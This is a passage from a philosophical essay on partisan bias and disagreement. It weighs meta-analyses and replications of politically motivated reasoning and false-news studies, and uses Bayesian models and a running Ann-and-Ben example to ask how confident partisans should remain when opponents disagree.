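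The correlation varied widely around the average, from close to zero in some experiments to almost 0.7 in others, and in some experiments one side was much more biased than the other. The researchers couldn't explain this variation by topic or method, but they had as few as three experiments on some topics, so they could easily have missed a real pattern. Bias was also weaker in unpublished experiments than in published ones (0.139 compared with 0.266), so journals may have made partisan bias look stronger than it is. However, liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in either group.

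The meta-analysis also covers only how people judge information they are given. In everyday life people choose what to read, and one side could be more biased in those choices. Several studies have found that conservatives seek out agreeable news more than liberals do, several have found no difference, and a few have found the opposite.

### Baron and Jost's objections

In *False Equivalence*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, Jonathan Baron and John Jost reject its conclusion. One of their objections is that most of the original researchers wanted to show that partisan bias exists, not to compare the two sides, and so had reason to pick issues on which both sides would show bias. An average over such issues might be a poor guide to politics as a whole.

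In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto, Clark and colleagues reply that the experiments covered many of the most contentious issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control, immigration, taxes and global warming. They also argue that a fair comparison needs topics that matter to both sides, and that such topics don't guarantee equal bias. For example, even if Democrats and Republicans were equally attached to their parties, Democrats might judge a policy by its content while Republicans judged it by who proposed it. The experiments could have revealed such a difference.

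The reply is convincing about the topics researchers tested. But nobody has a list of all political questions to sample from at random, as Ditto and colleagues point out, so their meta-analysis can't show that bias is equal across politics in general.

Baron and Jost also think other research suggests that intellectual virtues are more common among liberals in current American politics. Many studies have linked conservatism to dogmatism, a need for order and a dislike of uncertainty. These are general traits, though, and the meta-analysis measured particular judgments. If the traits made conservatives much more biased in judging political evidence, it is surprising that 51 experiments didn't show it. Ditto and colleagues also say that small changes in the wording of a questionnaire can determine whether liberals or conservatives look more dogmatic.

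The most serious objection is that the experiments may not measure irrational bias. Baron and Jost argue that it can be reasonable to judge new information by what one already believes.

### When unequal treatment of evidence is reasonable

Suppose Carla is 90 percent confident that the death penalty doesn't deter murder. She reads a short description of a study and thinks it is equally likely to be a good study, which would reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, or a poor one, which is no better than a coin toss. If the study finds no deterrent effect, she should become 62 percent confident that it is good. If it instead finds a deterrent effect, her confidence that it is good should drop to 26 percent, because a good study would rarely reach a result that is probably false.

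Carla would look biased in an experiment like the one from 1979, even though the calculation uses only her earlier belief and the rules of probability, not what she would like to be true. Whether she is reasonable overall depends on whether she had good reason to be 90 percent confident in the first place.

Ditto and colleagues reply that probability theory specifies how to combine an earlier belief with the strength of new evidence, but not how to judge that strength. Someone who judged evidence only by how well it fitted her beliefs would never discover that she was wrong. This is true, but Carla isn't doing that. Even after marking the unwelcome study down, she should lower her confidence that the death penalty has no deterrent effect from 90 percent to 79 percent. If she stayed at 90 percent, she would be treating the study as worthless, which her earlier belief doesn't justify. An experiment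 that records only her rating of the study can't show whether she stayed at 90 percent.

The reply is stronger where earlier beliefs have little to do with the judgment. In one experiment, people were more willing to accept an unclear mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate. Expecting a candidate to win is hardly a reason to apply a looser standard to that candidate's ballots. In another experiment, people who watched the same video of a protest were more likely to see intimidation if they opposed the protesters' cause.

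Ditto and colleagues also described four typical findings to 401 Americans, and over 90 percent called each one bias. For example, 98 percent called it bias when people rate a study's methods more highly because its result supports their politics. This suggests that the researchers use the word "bias" as most people do. But it doesn't refute Carla's calculation, which few of the 401 are likely to have considered.

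Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, develop the objection into a criticism of both standard designs. Reversing a study's result is meant to change only whether people welcome it, but it also changes other things that can affect their reasoning, such as how well the result fits what they already believe. Switching the party behind a policy has the same problem, since people can infer something about what a policy would do from which party supports it. So the experiments show that politics affects people's judgments, but not that their wishes are the cause.

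This makes the comparison between left and right harder to interpret. Reasonable inference alone could produce equal gaps in liberals' and conservatives' ratings if both are equally sure of their views. It could also produce a larger gap on one side if that side is surer, even though both reason equally well. The objection weakens the evidence that the two sides are equally biased, but it would also weaken evidence from the same designs that one side is more biased.

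If Carla's unequal treatment of the studies is reasonable, Dan's may be too. Each then has less reason to call the other biased, which also affects the symmetry argument. But they would still disagree, and each would still need a good reason for their initial confidence.

Ditto and colleagues accept that people who know little about a policy may reasonably rely on a party they trust. Two large experiments in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) partly fit this explanation. Giving people information about the policy reduced the influence of the party's position on their opinions, but getting them to think harder did not. One would expect the first result if people had been using the party's position to fill a gap in their knowledge. If mental laziness were the main problem, thinking harder should have reduced the party's influence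 too.

### Do better reasoners show less bias?

Tasks with a correct answer avoid some of these difficulties. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. For some participants the study was about a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They kept the numbers the same but swapped the column headings, so that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

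The task is harder than it looks. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75 percent of the cities with gun control and 84 percent of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. Many people instead compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

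In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59 percent of participants got the answer wrong. On the question about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever the correct answer was. On the question about a handgun ban, numerical skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Among highly numerate people, those who would welcome the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

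The researchers suggest that this bias can serve a person's interests. A citizen who is wrong about handgun bans loses almost nothing, because one person's opinion doesn't change policy, but she can lose a great deal by disagreeing with friends and colleagues. A numerate person might therefore do the harder calculation only when she dislikes the quick answer.

Later experiments mostly haven't found the same pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had argued that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans. They kept the original numbers and tested five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police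 accountability and taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better whether or not they would welcome the answer, and this partisan gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. On gun control alone, the gap was larger among the less numerate half (19 points) than among the more numerate half (2 points), though the difference could be due to chance.

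The idea that numerical skill makes partisan bias worse now has little support from this task. If Ann is good with numbers, she has some reason to trust her reading of a table, but her skill doesn't give her reason to think her politics had no effect on it, because numerate people showed the partisan gap too.

Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what participants already believed about each policy. Accounting for those beliefs reduced the gap due to political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Earlier beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is good evidence that Carla's sort of reasoning doesn't explain the whole partisan gap, although a single measure of earlier beliefs may miss part of what people thought.

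Tests of logic also have correct answers. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, the study Carter and McKenna cite, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people 16 short political arguments. One had the premises that all dangerous drugs should be illegal and that marijuana is a dangerous drug, and the conclusion that marijuana should be illegal. Participants had to assume the premises were true and decide only whether the conclusion followed. They got 73 percent right, and their politics had only a modest effect on their answers. But the effect appeared again among 1,489 people who had first had some training in logic, and in a nationally representative sample of 1,109.

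Liberals were better at spotting flawed arguments for conservative conclusions, and conservatives were better at spotting flawed arguments for liberal ones. Ann would probably learn more about what is wrong with her case for concealed carry from Ben than from another member of her shooting club.

Gampa and colleagues don't say which side was more biased, because the arguments didn't divide the two sides equally. In the representative sample, liberals agreed with the liberal conclusions 0.39 points more than with the conservative ones, while conservatives favored the conservative conclusions by 1.48 points. This difference could have produced a larger effect among conservatives. On arguments with no political content, the two groups did equally well.

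*The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) shows how easily one side can falsely appear more biased than the other. It measured how far people's predictions of the 2016 US presidential election moved toward the result they wanted, and Donald Trump's supporters at first seemed more biased than Hillary Clinton's. But many people who expected their candidate to win were already certain of it, so they couldn't become more confident. This affected Clinton's supporters more, because 279 participants both wanted and expected her to win, compared with 127 for Trump.

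### Who believes false news?

Studies of false news give more support to the idea that the two sides differ. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) cites research finding that more than 90 percent of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. Conservatives also interacted with such sites more on social media. Some experiments have found that conservatives are worse at telling true news from false, but others have found no difference.

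The result can depend on which headlines the researcher picks. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed a well-known study in which Clinton supporters distinguished true from false headlines better than Trump supporters. The study used 24 headlines, balanced between true and false and between the two parties. He drew 500 random sets of 16 from these, keeping the balance, and Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2 percent of the sets. With a slightly different selection, the original researchers could easily have reported no difference.

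For his own study, he took a random sample of 80 political stories from two large collections, one from Google News and one from three fact-checking organisations. Of these, 49 were true and 31 false. He then asked 1,393 Americans to each rate the accuracy of eight stories on a scale from 0 to 6. The model he fitted to the ratings predicts that extremely liberal people rate true stories 1.13 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.6 points for extremely conservative people.

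Conservatives did worse at telling true stories from false ones, but liberals were more influenced by whether a story suited their politics, which is the sense of bias used in the meta-analysis. Both differences were modest and tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg chose subsets of stories balanced between the two sides. In the full sample, the false stories leaned conservative.

A balanced set of stories is a fairer test of how people's minds work, while a random sample tells us more about what people end up believing, if it resembles the news they actually see. But a random sample depends on the list it comes from, and fact-checkers decide which claims to check. If conservatives think fact-checkers pick too many conservative claims, they can reasonably worry about how the 40 stories from fact-checkers were selected, but that is no reason to doubt that the false stories are false.

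Even if both sides are equally biased, one can also believe more false claims because more of the claims in circulation suit it. Brewminate's *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions* raises this possibility. As a made-up example, suppose everyone believes 40 percent of the false claims that suit their side and 20 percent of those that don't. If 70 of 100 false claims suit conservatives and 30 suit liberals, a conservative who sees all 100 will believe 34 of them, and a liberal who sees them all will believe 26.

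People's choice of news can widen the gap. When Clemm von Hohenberg simulated readers who mostly see stories that suit their own side, the simulated conservatives came across 25 false stories on average and the liberals about 14. If a conservative's usual sources carry more false stories, she has a reason to put less trust in what she has learned from them, even if liberals are just as biased.

### Equal bias, equal accuracy and equal merit

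Baron and Jost argue that it makes no sense to discuss bias without standards for accuracy and consistency. The dispute is partly about which standard to use. If bias means treating similar evidence differently, psychologists can measure it without deciding who is right. If it means departing systematically from the truth, as Kelly's account allows, they have to check people's beliefs against the facts. By that standard, a side whose errors mostly lean one way counts as more biased, however carefully its members reason.

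We can't tell how people reason just from how accurate their beliefs are. Ditto and colleagues point out that two groups could process information equally well and still reach different beliefs because they received different information. One group's newspapers might be more accurate for commercial reasons unrelated to how its readers think. Bias can even lead people to a true belief. For example, the researchers predict that liberals would find weak studies supporting climate change just as persuasive as strong ones.

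Which side is more biased is a separate question from which side has better policies. Supporters and opponents of votes for women may have been equally quick to dismiss each other's arguments, but women's right to vote didn't depend on whether they were. Ditto and colleagues likewise say that psychological similarity between liberals and conservatives doesn't make their ideologies morally equal.

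Individuals can also differ greatly in how biased they are, even if the two sides are equally biased on average. In an essay in Persuasion, Dan Williams warns against treating everyone as equally biased and gives Elon Musk as his example. He thinks "bias" is far too weak a word for what Musk posts on X, and that the American right-wing media around Musk have stopped even pretending to care about the truth. He also accuses two of the other side's institutions, *The New York Times* and the BBC, of selecting and framing facts to support particular narratives. But he thinks it would be a serious mistake to treat their faults as equal to those of Musk and the right-wing media.

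The meta-analysis doesn't contradict Williams. It compares the average judgments of ordinary liberals and conservatives, so it doesn't measure how honest a particular politician is or how well a particular newspaper checks its stories. His essay also doesn't show that the average conservative is more biased than the average liberal, because he offers examples rather than measurements, and his impression of the two sides' media may depend on which posts and articles he has seen.

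He also warns that people who dwell on everyone's bias may stop taking positions, which would avoid bias but leave them no better informed.

### From averages to a single dispute

An average over many topics may not hold for the topic in dispute. Ditto and colleagues describe two experiments from 2009, one in which only liberals showed a bias and one in which only conservatives did. Liberals were less willing to sacrifice someone in a moral dilemma if he had a stereotypically African American name, whereas the name made no difference to conservatives. Conservatives were more forgiving of civilian deaths when American rather than Iraqi forces had caused them, whereas liberals judged both alike. If liberals are more biased about some questions and conservatives about others, the two sides can be equally biased overall and still differ in how biased they are about the question Ann and Ben are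 discussing.

Ann and Ben may also be unlike the average member of their sides. Most of these experiments show that people rate welcome information more favorably on average, but that gap can arise if everyone is slightly biased or if a few people are extremely biased and the rest are fair. So Ann can't infer from the results how biased she or Ben is.

These findings do make it harder for her to exempt herself on the grounds that her side is less biased. Both sides showed clear bias in the meta-analysis, and even if future research found a modest difference, people on the less biased side would still need to allow for some bias of their own. What she knows about Ben should also count for more than his party's average. She can learn more about his judgment from his willingness to give up a favourite study over an error than from any comparison of liberals and conservatives.

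## How far should confidence fall?

Ann may accept that she and Ben are both probably biased about guns and still not know how much less confident she should be. A small model shows what the answer depends on. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A simple model

Suppose a clear thinker gets yes-or-no questions about gun policy right 80 percent of the time, and a biased person only 50 percent of the time, because the bias fixes the verdict whatever the facts are. If there is a 60 percent chance that Ann is biased on one of these questions, her chance of getting it right is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

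Ann concludes that concealed carry reduces crime, and Ben concludes that it doesn't. Write R for reliability. If the claim is true, the probability of this pair of verdicts is R(Ann) × (1 − R(Ben)), because she has to be right and he has to be wrong. If the claim is false, the probability is (1 − R(Ann)) × R(Ben). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives:

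odds that Ann is right = prior odds × R(Ann)/(1 − R(Ann)) × (1 − R(Ben))/R(Ben)

The prior odds are the odds that her answer is correct before anyone counts either verdict as evidence. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a credence of 0.75.

The rule assumes that the two verdicts are independent given the truth. If someone already knew whether concealed carry reduces crime, learning Ann's verdict would not help them predict Ben's. The rule also assumes that each person is as reliable when the claim is true as when it is false. In this model, reliability means the chance that a witness asserts a claim when it is true. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, distinguish this from the chance that a claim is true when a witness asserts it.

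Averaging the two credences would be simpler, but it conflicts with Bayesian updating, as Jehle and Fitelson (2009) show in *What is the "Equal Weight View"?* The order in which people receive the same information shouldn't affect their final credences, but with averaging it can. In one of the paper's examples, two people who average their credences and then learn a new fact end up at 0.59 on a related claim. If they learn the fact first and then average, they end up at 0.51.

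The table starts from even prior odds and shows Ann's credence in her own answer after Ben disagrees.

| Ann's assumption | R(Ann) | R(Ben) | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of them is biased | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Only Ben may be biased | 0.80 | 0.62 | 71% |
| Both may be biased, to the same degree | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| Both may be biased, but Ann's risk is 40% and Ben's is 60% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 57% |
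| Ben is certainly biased, and Ann may be | 0.62 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Ben is anti-reliable, and Ann is unbiased | 0.80 | 0.40 | 86% |

Ann's confidence is 71 percent rather than 50 only because she exempts herself from the suspicion of bias. If she has a real but modest advantage over Ben, she may stay slightly above 50 percent. Even if she knows that his verdict is worthless, she can't return to 80 percent, because her own possible bias limits her to 62.

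The table also shows that doubts about bias and doubts about disagreement don't simply add up. If Ann ignores bias, Ben's disagreement lowers her confidence from 80 percent to 50. If she allows for bias in both of them, her confidence is 62 percent before she hears from him and 50 afterwards. His disagreement then lowers it by 12 points instead of 30, because disagreement from a possibly biased opponent is weaker evidence.

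In this model, Ann treats her own verdict as an instrument reading, much like one from Enoch's truthometer. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) explores the difficulties of doing this but suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that they may be less serious than they look.

### Falling back on other evidence

Ann ended at 50 percent in two of these cases only because the prior odds were even. Suppose instead that she has other evidence, which affected neither her verdict nor Ben's, that makes her answer 70 percent likely. If both verdicts are worthless, each has a reliability of 0.5, so the rule multiplies the prior odds by 1 and her credence should stay at 70 percent.

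The same happens if both have a reliability of 0.62, since equally reliable opposing verdicts cancel out. Ann would have been 79 percent confident before hearing from Ben, and his disagreement takes her back to 70. So someone who discovers that bias has made her judgment useless should believe what the remaining evidence supports, rather than automatically suspend judgment.

Discounting her own verdict could also take her confidence well below 50 percent. If the other evidence makes her answer only 20 percent likely, a verdict in its favour would raise her confidence to 50 percent if she had reasoned clearly. Once she learns that her verdict was worthless, her confidence should return to 20 percent.

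The other evidence has to be separate from the reasoning behind her verdict, or she will count the same evidence twice. On Christensen's view, rereading the crime studies wouldn't provide separate evidence, whereas Kelly would still let the studies themselves count. The model can't settle that dispute, because she needs a prior before she can use it to calculate her credence.

### When the verdict was predictable

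The model so far leaves out the direction of the bias, which mattered in the case of Aksel's father. Ann likes guns, so if she is biased, she will say that concealed carry reduces crime. If the claim is true, the probability that she says so is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.92. If it is false, the probability is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.68. Starting from even odds, her endorsement should therefore raise credence in the claim from 50 percent to only 0.92/(0.92 + 0.68), or 57.5 percent.

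If she had concluded that concealed carry doesn't reduce crime, she could have been 80 percent confident, because she could have reached that conclusion only by thinking clearly. She will reach the conclusion she likes 80 percent of the time, so her average accuracy is still 0.8 × 57.5 + 0.2 × 80 = 62 percent. Confidence of 62 percent is therefore too high for the conclusions she likes and too low for the ones she doesn't.

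Mulligan, in *A Bayesian solution to Hallsson's puzzle*, applies this kind of reasoning to political opponents. The puzzle, raised by the philosopher Bjørn Hallsson, is that clever, well-informed partisans seem to deserve more attention but may also be better at reasoning their way to whatever they want to believe. Mulligan imagines someone who is 80 percent confident that humans are causing climate change. This person meets a brilliant conservative who would deny the claim whatever the evidence. Because the denial is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the person should stay at 80 percent. A less brilliant conservative, who always denies the claim if it is false but only 70 percent of the time if it is true, should lower the person's confidence to 74 percent.

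Hallsson's worry depends partly on the idea that ability strengthens political bias, which recent experiments with numerical tasks mostly don't support. Mulligan's calculation doesn't depend on that idea, because an opponent's answer provides no new information if it was certain in advance, however able the opponent is.

But in Hallsson's cases, the person asking the question is also a firm partisan with a view typical of their side. Mulligan starts from that person's 80 percent confidence and asks how an opponent's disagreement should change it. Under the symmetry argument, the person should also ask how much of that confidence, like the opponent's, was settled before they looked at the evidence. On climate change, most of it could remain, because the scientific reports support the claim whatever the person's party. On concealed carry, the main neutral review was inconclusive, so Ann has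 much less evidence to support her view.

### A thousand allies

Ann might hope to make up for her unreliability by pointing to the people who agree with her. This would work well if their verdicts were independent. Starting from even odds, if ten people with a reliability of 0.62 all gave the same answer, that answer would be 99 percent likely to be true. The Marquis de Condorcet used the same idea in a theorem he published in 1785: if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Elga, like Kelly, accepts that enough independent peers should outweigh one's own opinion.

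But political allies are rarely independent. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan describes three professional gamblers with equally good records, each 80 percent confident that a certain horse will win. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. The first gambler learns nothing from the second, who is practically a copy of her. The third gambler's agreement should raise her confidence, from 80 to 92 percent with Mulligan's illustrative figures.

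If Ann's thousand allies are copies of her in this sense, their agreement leaves her at 62 percent. It could even lower that figure. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that one bias fixes everybody's verdict, and a 40 percent chance that they all think clearly, each being right 80 percent of the time and making mistakes independently. If three of them agree, including Ann, their answer is about 62 percent likely to be true. If ten agree, the figure is only 53 percent, because ten clear thinkers would seldom be unanimous. If all thousand agree, it is almost exactly 50 percent.

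This result depends on the question being hard. Clear thinkers are also unanimous when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is about the shape of the Earth. But on a question where careful people would probably disagree, a group with some dissenters may be better evidence than a unanimous one.

People can also go wrong together without being biased, if they all rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If there is a 20 percent chance that the available gun studies point the wrong way, the majority of even a very large group of excellent readers has only about an 80 percent chance of being right.

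One rough correction is to count dependent opinions as fewer than they are. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, each could get a weight of three fifths. They leave open whether any simple formula covers the general case. Ann would also need to know how dependent her allies' opinions are, and people usually don't know this about their sources. For that reason, *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) calls a Bayesian rule that assumes independence a heuristic at best.

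Correlated errors matter between opponents too. If Ann's reliability is 0.68, Ben's is 0.62 and their errors are independent, then out of 100 questions Ann alone is right on about 26 and Ben alone on about 20. Ann is therefore right in 57 percent of their disagreements, as the table shows. If they rely on the same studies, they may both be right on 56 questions, with Ann alone right on 12 and Ben alone on 6. Ann is then right in two thirds of their disagreements. A small advantage matters more when opponents share most of their mistakes, because the better judge is right in a larger share of the disputes that remain. If they are equally reliable, each still has a 50 percent chance of being right when they disagree, however correlated their errors are.

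### Where did the starting point come from?

Ann could try to avoid this by appealing to a higher prior. Perhaps she and Ben began with different expectations about guns, she at 70 percent and he at 30, and each has updated correctly since. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that people can't reasonably leave such a difference unexplained.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They attribute their disagreement to different priors (the probabilities they had before any evidence). Hanson asks each of them to consider what it would have been reasonable to believe before learning which prior they would have. He calls this earlier state of opinion a *pre-prior*. Elga notes that it resembles his own idea of what a person thinks when she sets aside her reasoning about a dispute.

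Hanson's condition, *pre-rationality*, is that a person's actual prior should equal what she would believe if she started from her pre-prior and then learned which priors everyone had received. Applied to Ann and Ben, it works as follows:

1. If Ann learns that she received 70 percent and Ben 30, she should be 70 percent confident that concealed carry reduces crime.
2. If she learns that they received the opposite priors, she should be 30 percent confident.
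3. So she must think that which of them received which prior is evidence about whether concealed carry reduces crime.
4. But if chance decided who grew up in which family, and would have done so in the same way whatever the truth about guns, it isn't evidence about guns at all.
5. She should then have the same credence in both cases, so she and Ben should have the same prior.

To keep her 70 percent, Ann has to believe that whatever gave her this prior was sensitive to the truth about guns, and that Ben's prior adds no information once she knows her own. Hanson thinks that ordinary scientific accounts of how people get their attitudes offer little support for this. If there were a gene for optimism, a woman would be no more likely than her sister to inherit it, even in a world where optimism was justified. Children who copy the adults around them don't seem to differ much in how well they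 pick adults who are right.

Ann may reply that she grew up around guns and learned things that Ben never did. Hanson would count that as a difference in information, not in priors. Ann could tell Ben what she learned, and it would belong with the other evidence.

Hanson's argument doesn't imply that the shared prior should be 50 percent, only that Ann and Ben should have the same one. It also allows them to have different priors if they disagree about where their priors came from. And Ann could reject the condition itself, since nobody has ever had a pre-prior without a prior, and any belief about where priors come from already depends on some starting point. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online commentary, calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration.

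Ann can see the difficulty without accepting the formal condition. Hanson describes a person who strongly believes that fleas sing, then learns that the belief came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It would seem irrational to keep the belief just because it was there from the start. If Ann's 70 percent came from her family, her family is one more source whose reliability she has to estimate.

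### Where would the numbers come from?

The model treats bias as all or nothing. It uses yes-or-no verdicts, so it leaves out how sure each person is. It also leaves out the arguments they give each other.

Above all, it doesn't explain how anyone would learn the numbers. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how far one should trust a given adviser, a question he considers huge, difficult and different for every subject. In one of Mulligan's examples, a person combines the opinions of ten others. The arithmetic is easy, but she must first rate everyone's competence, which is hard. Experiments on partisan bias don't provide these ratings, because they don't measure how often a particular person reaches the wrong conclusion.

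Some of the results depend on the numbers much more than others. If Ann's chance of being biased could be anything from 20 to 90 percent, her reliability could be anything from 0.74 to 0.53, so she can't say precisely how confident she should have been before she met Ben. But whatever her chance of being biased is, her confidence should be 50 percent after they disagree, as long as Ben's chance is the same and the prior odds are even.

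She therefore mainly needs to estimate how much her risk of bias differs from Ben's. If she starts from even odds and puts his risk at 60 percent, she can be 70 percent confident after he disagrees only if she puts her own risk below 3 percent.

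## Does agreeing with one's party on everything show that something has gone wrong?

So far, Ann and Ben have argued only about whether concealed carry reduces crime. Suppose they also disagree about abortion, a carbon tax, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, racial bias in policing and business regulation. Ann takes the typical conservative position on all nine issues and Ben takes the typical liberal one. Joshi thinks this pattern gives each of them a reason for doubt that they wouldn't have if they disagreed about only one issue.

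Joshi starts from the claim that the issues are orthogonal, meaning that an answer to one doesn't commit anyone to answers on the others. If Ann is right about all nine, Ben is wrong about all nine. Ignorance wouldn't explain this, because someone who knew nothing about politics should still get about half of such questions right. Ann has to explain why millions of people on Ben's side get nearly every question wrong, and Joshi doubts that she can.

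"Commit" may be too strong a word. In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden notes that supporting public health care doesn't commit anyone to supporting public education, though the two are clearly related. He suggests calling beliefs orthogonal if they are probabilistically independent given only the first-order evidence. Joshi's argument works equally well with this definition.

How much Ann has to explain depends on how confident she is. If she has a credence of 0.9 in each of her nine views, she expects to be right about 8.1 of the issues and Ben to be right about 0.9. If her credence in each is 0.6, she expects 5.4 for herself and 3.6 for Ben, a difference that hardly needs explaining. Joshi accepts that there is very little pressure on someone who considers the other side only slightly anti-reliable.

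### How closely do opinions cluster?

Joshi cites a 2018 survey by Simon Cullen, who asked 406 paid online participants how far they agreed with a claim about each of the nine issues. Ignoring the sign, the correlations between their political identity and their answers ranged from 0.478 to 0.576. Answers to seemingly unrelated questions were also correlated, at 0.441 for the minimum wage and policing, for example. For comparison, Joshi puts the correlation between height and weight among male college students at about 0.4. A search for underlying factors found only one, roughly a left-right scale, which explained 44.2 percent of the variation in the answers.

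Correlations of this size leave many exceptions. If two yes-or-no questions each split the public evenly and the answers correlated at 0.4, we could use someone's answer to one to guess their answer to the other correctly 70 percent of the time. In *Plus Noise* (Econlib, 2015), the economist Bryan Caplan describes political opinion as roughly one-dimensional "plus noise", but he thinks trying to predict one specific opinion from an unrelated one, such as abortion from gun control, is almost fruitless.

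Some people's opinions cluster more than others'. Joshi discusses research by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who found that Americans' views on race and economics go together but are less closely related to their views on religious questions such as abortion. Among the fifth of white Americans with the most human capital (roughly, education and skills), all these views are much more closely related. Joshi's argument doesn't depend on opinions falling along a single left-right scale, because immigration, the minimum wage and affirmative action all belong to the racial and economic group and still seem orthogonal.

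Newer data show that the clusters have moved apart. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, used American surveys from 1988 to 2024 covering 14 issues. For each survey, an algorithm sorted respondents into two groups so that opinions within each group were as similar as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the groups' positions grew from 0.22 to 0.36. Nearly all the increase came between 2008 and 2020, and the distance then fell slightly by 2024.

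The algorithm has to put everyone in one of two groups, so it would find two groups even in a public with no natural divide. The increase is therefore better evidence than the groups themselves. Many of the 14 questions are also closely related, including five about inequality between black and white Americans. The result on abortion is the most useful for Joshi. In 1988 the right-leaning group wasn't necessarily more restrictive on abortion than the left-leaning group, but now restrictive views tend to come with right-leaning views on other issues. If logic connected these views, the connection should have been there in 1988 too.

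It is harder to say how many people accept a whole package. In polls compiled by WashU, 86 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called themselves pro-choice, while 88 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans wanted stricter gun laws. If both polls describe the same population, at least 74 percent of Democrats take both liberal positions and at least 51 percent of Republicans take neither. The proportion who follow their party on nine issues must be smaller, and Joshi's argument is mainly about those people.

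### Nine right out of nine

A simpler argument also suggests that Ann is probably wrong about something. If she has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of nine independent issues, her chance of being right on all nine is about 13 percent (0.8⁹). She should expect one or two mistakes even if she is unbiased.

A voter who agrees with the conservatives on five issues and the liberals on four also has only a 13 percent chance of being right on all nine, so the result doesn't depend on parties or on Ben. It also doesn't give Ann a reason to lower her confidence in any particular view, since she can be 80 percent confident of each and still expect to be wrong about at least one.

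Joshi's argument is also meant to show that if social pressure or one-sided news explains why Ann's views match her party's, her 80 percent confidence was too high to begin with.

### The physics quiz

Experts also agree with each other on questions that have little to do with one another. Joshi imagines giving the public a difficult multiple-choice quiz on several unrelated areas of physics. The physicists would cluster around the true answers, and they wouldn't need to worry that most people had answered differently. But the laypeople would be guessing, so their answers wouldn't form a second cluster. Politics has two clusters, so Ann can't simply compare her side to the physicists and Ben's to the laypeople.

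People may find anti-reliable opponents easy to imagine because they confuse ignorance with systematic error. Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, notes that a clueless person asked to name the current president will almost certainly get it wrong, because there are many wrong answers. The same person would get about half of a set of true-or-false questions right. To get nearly all of them wrong, he would have to respond to the evidence systematically, but in the wrong direction.

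One mistake can produce many others if the questions are related. Joshi's example is an engineer who uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and so gets every calculation for a landing wrong. He also considers whether the public is consistently wrong where it disagrees with economists about trade, profits, corporations and employment. He replies that the public's answers vary too much to form a tight cluster, and that human economic intuitions evolved in small groups, which may explain the errors. This case weakens his argument a little, because it shows that large groups may go wrong in predictable ways. But these questions are all about economics, and Ann needs an explanation that also covers abortion and policing.

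The quiz also shows that a side can be wrong about most *disputed* questions without being anti-reliable overall. Suppose a physicist gets 90 percent of two-option questions right and a layperson guesses. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 50, and the layperson will be right on only about five of those. Similarly, Ben's side could be wrong about most issues it disputes with Ann's just because it is much less reliable.

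Hedden makes a related objection. Liberals and conservatives agree on a vast number of political questions, such as whether slavery should be illegal, but people stop thinking of these questions as political once both sides agree. So even if Ben is wrong about all nine disputed issues, he may be right about most political questions.

Copying explains why so many people on Ben's side make the *same* mistakes, whereas guessing doesn't. If a few unreliable leaders choose the party's positions and millions of people adopt them, those people will share the leaders' mistakes. So Joshi seems to overstate how hard it is to explain why one side would be consistently wrong. But Ben can explain Ann's views the same way, so Ann still needs a reason to think that his side, rather than hers, copied bad answers.

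### Could one side have a better starting point?

Perhaps the issues only look unrelated, and one principle connects them. Liberals might support a higher minimum wage and affirmative action because they think helping people matters more the worse off those people are. If that principle is right, conservatives who reject it could be wrong about both policies for the same reason.

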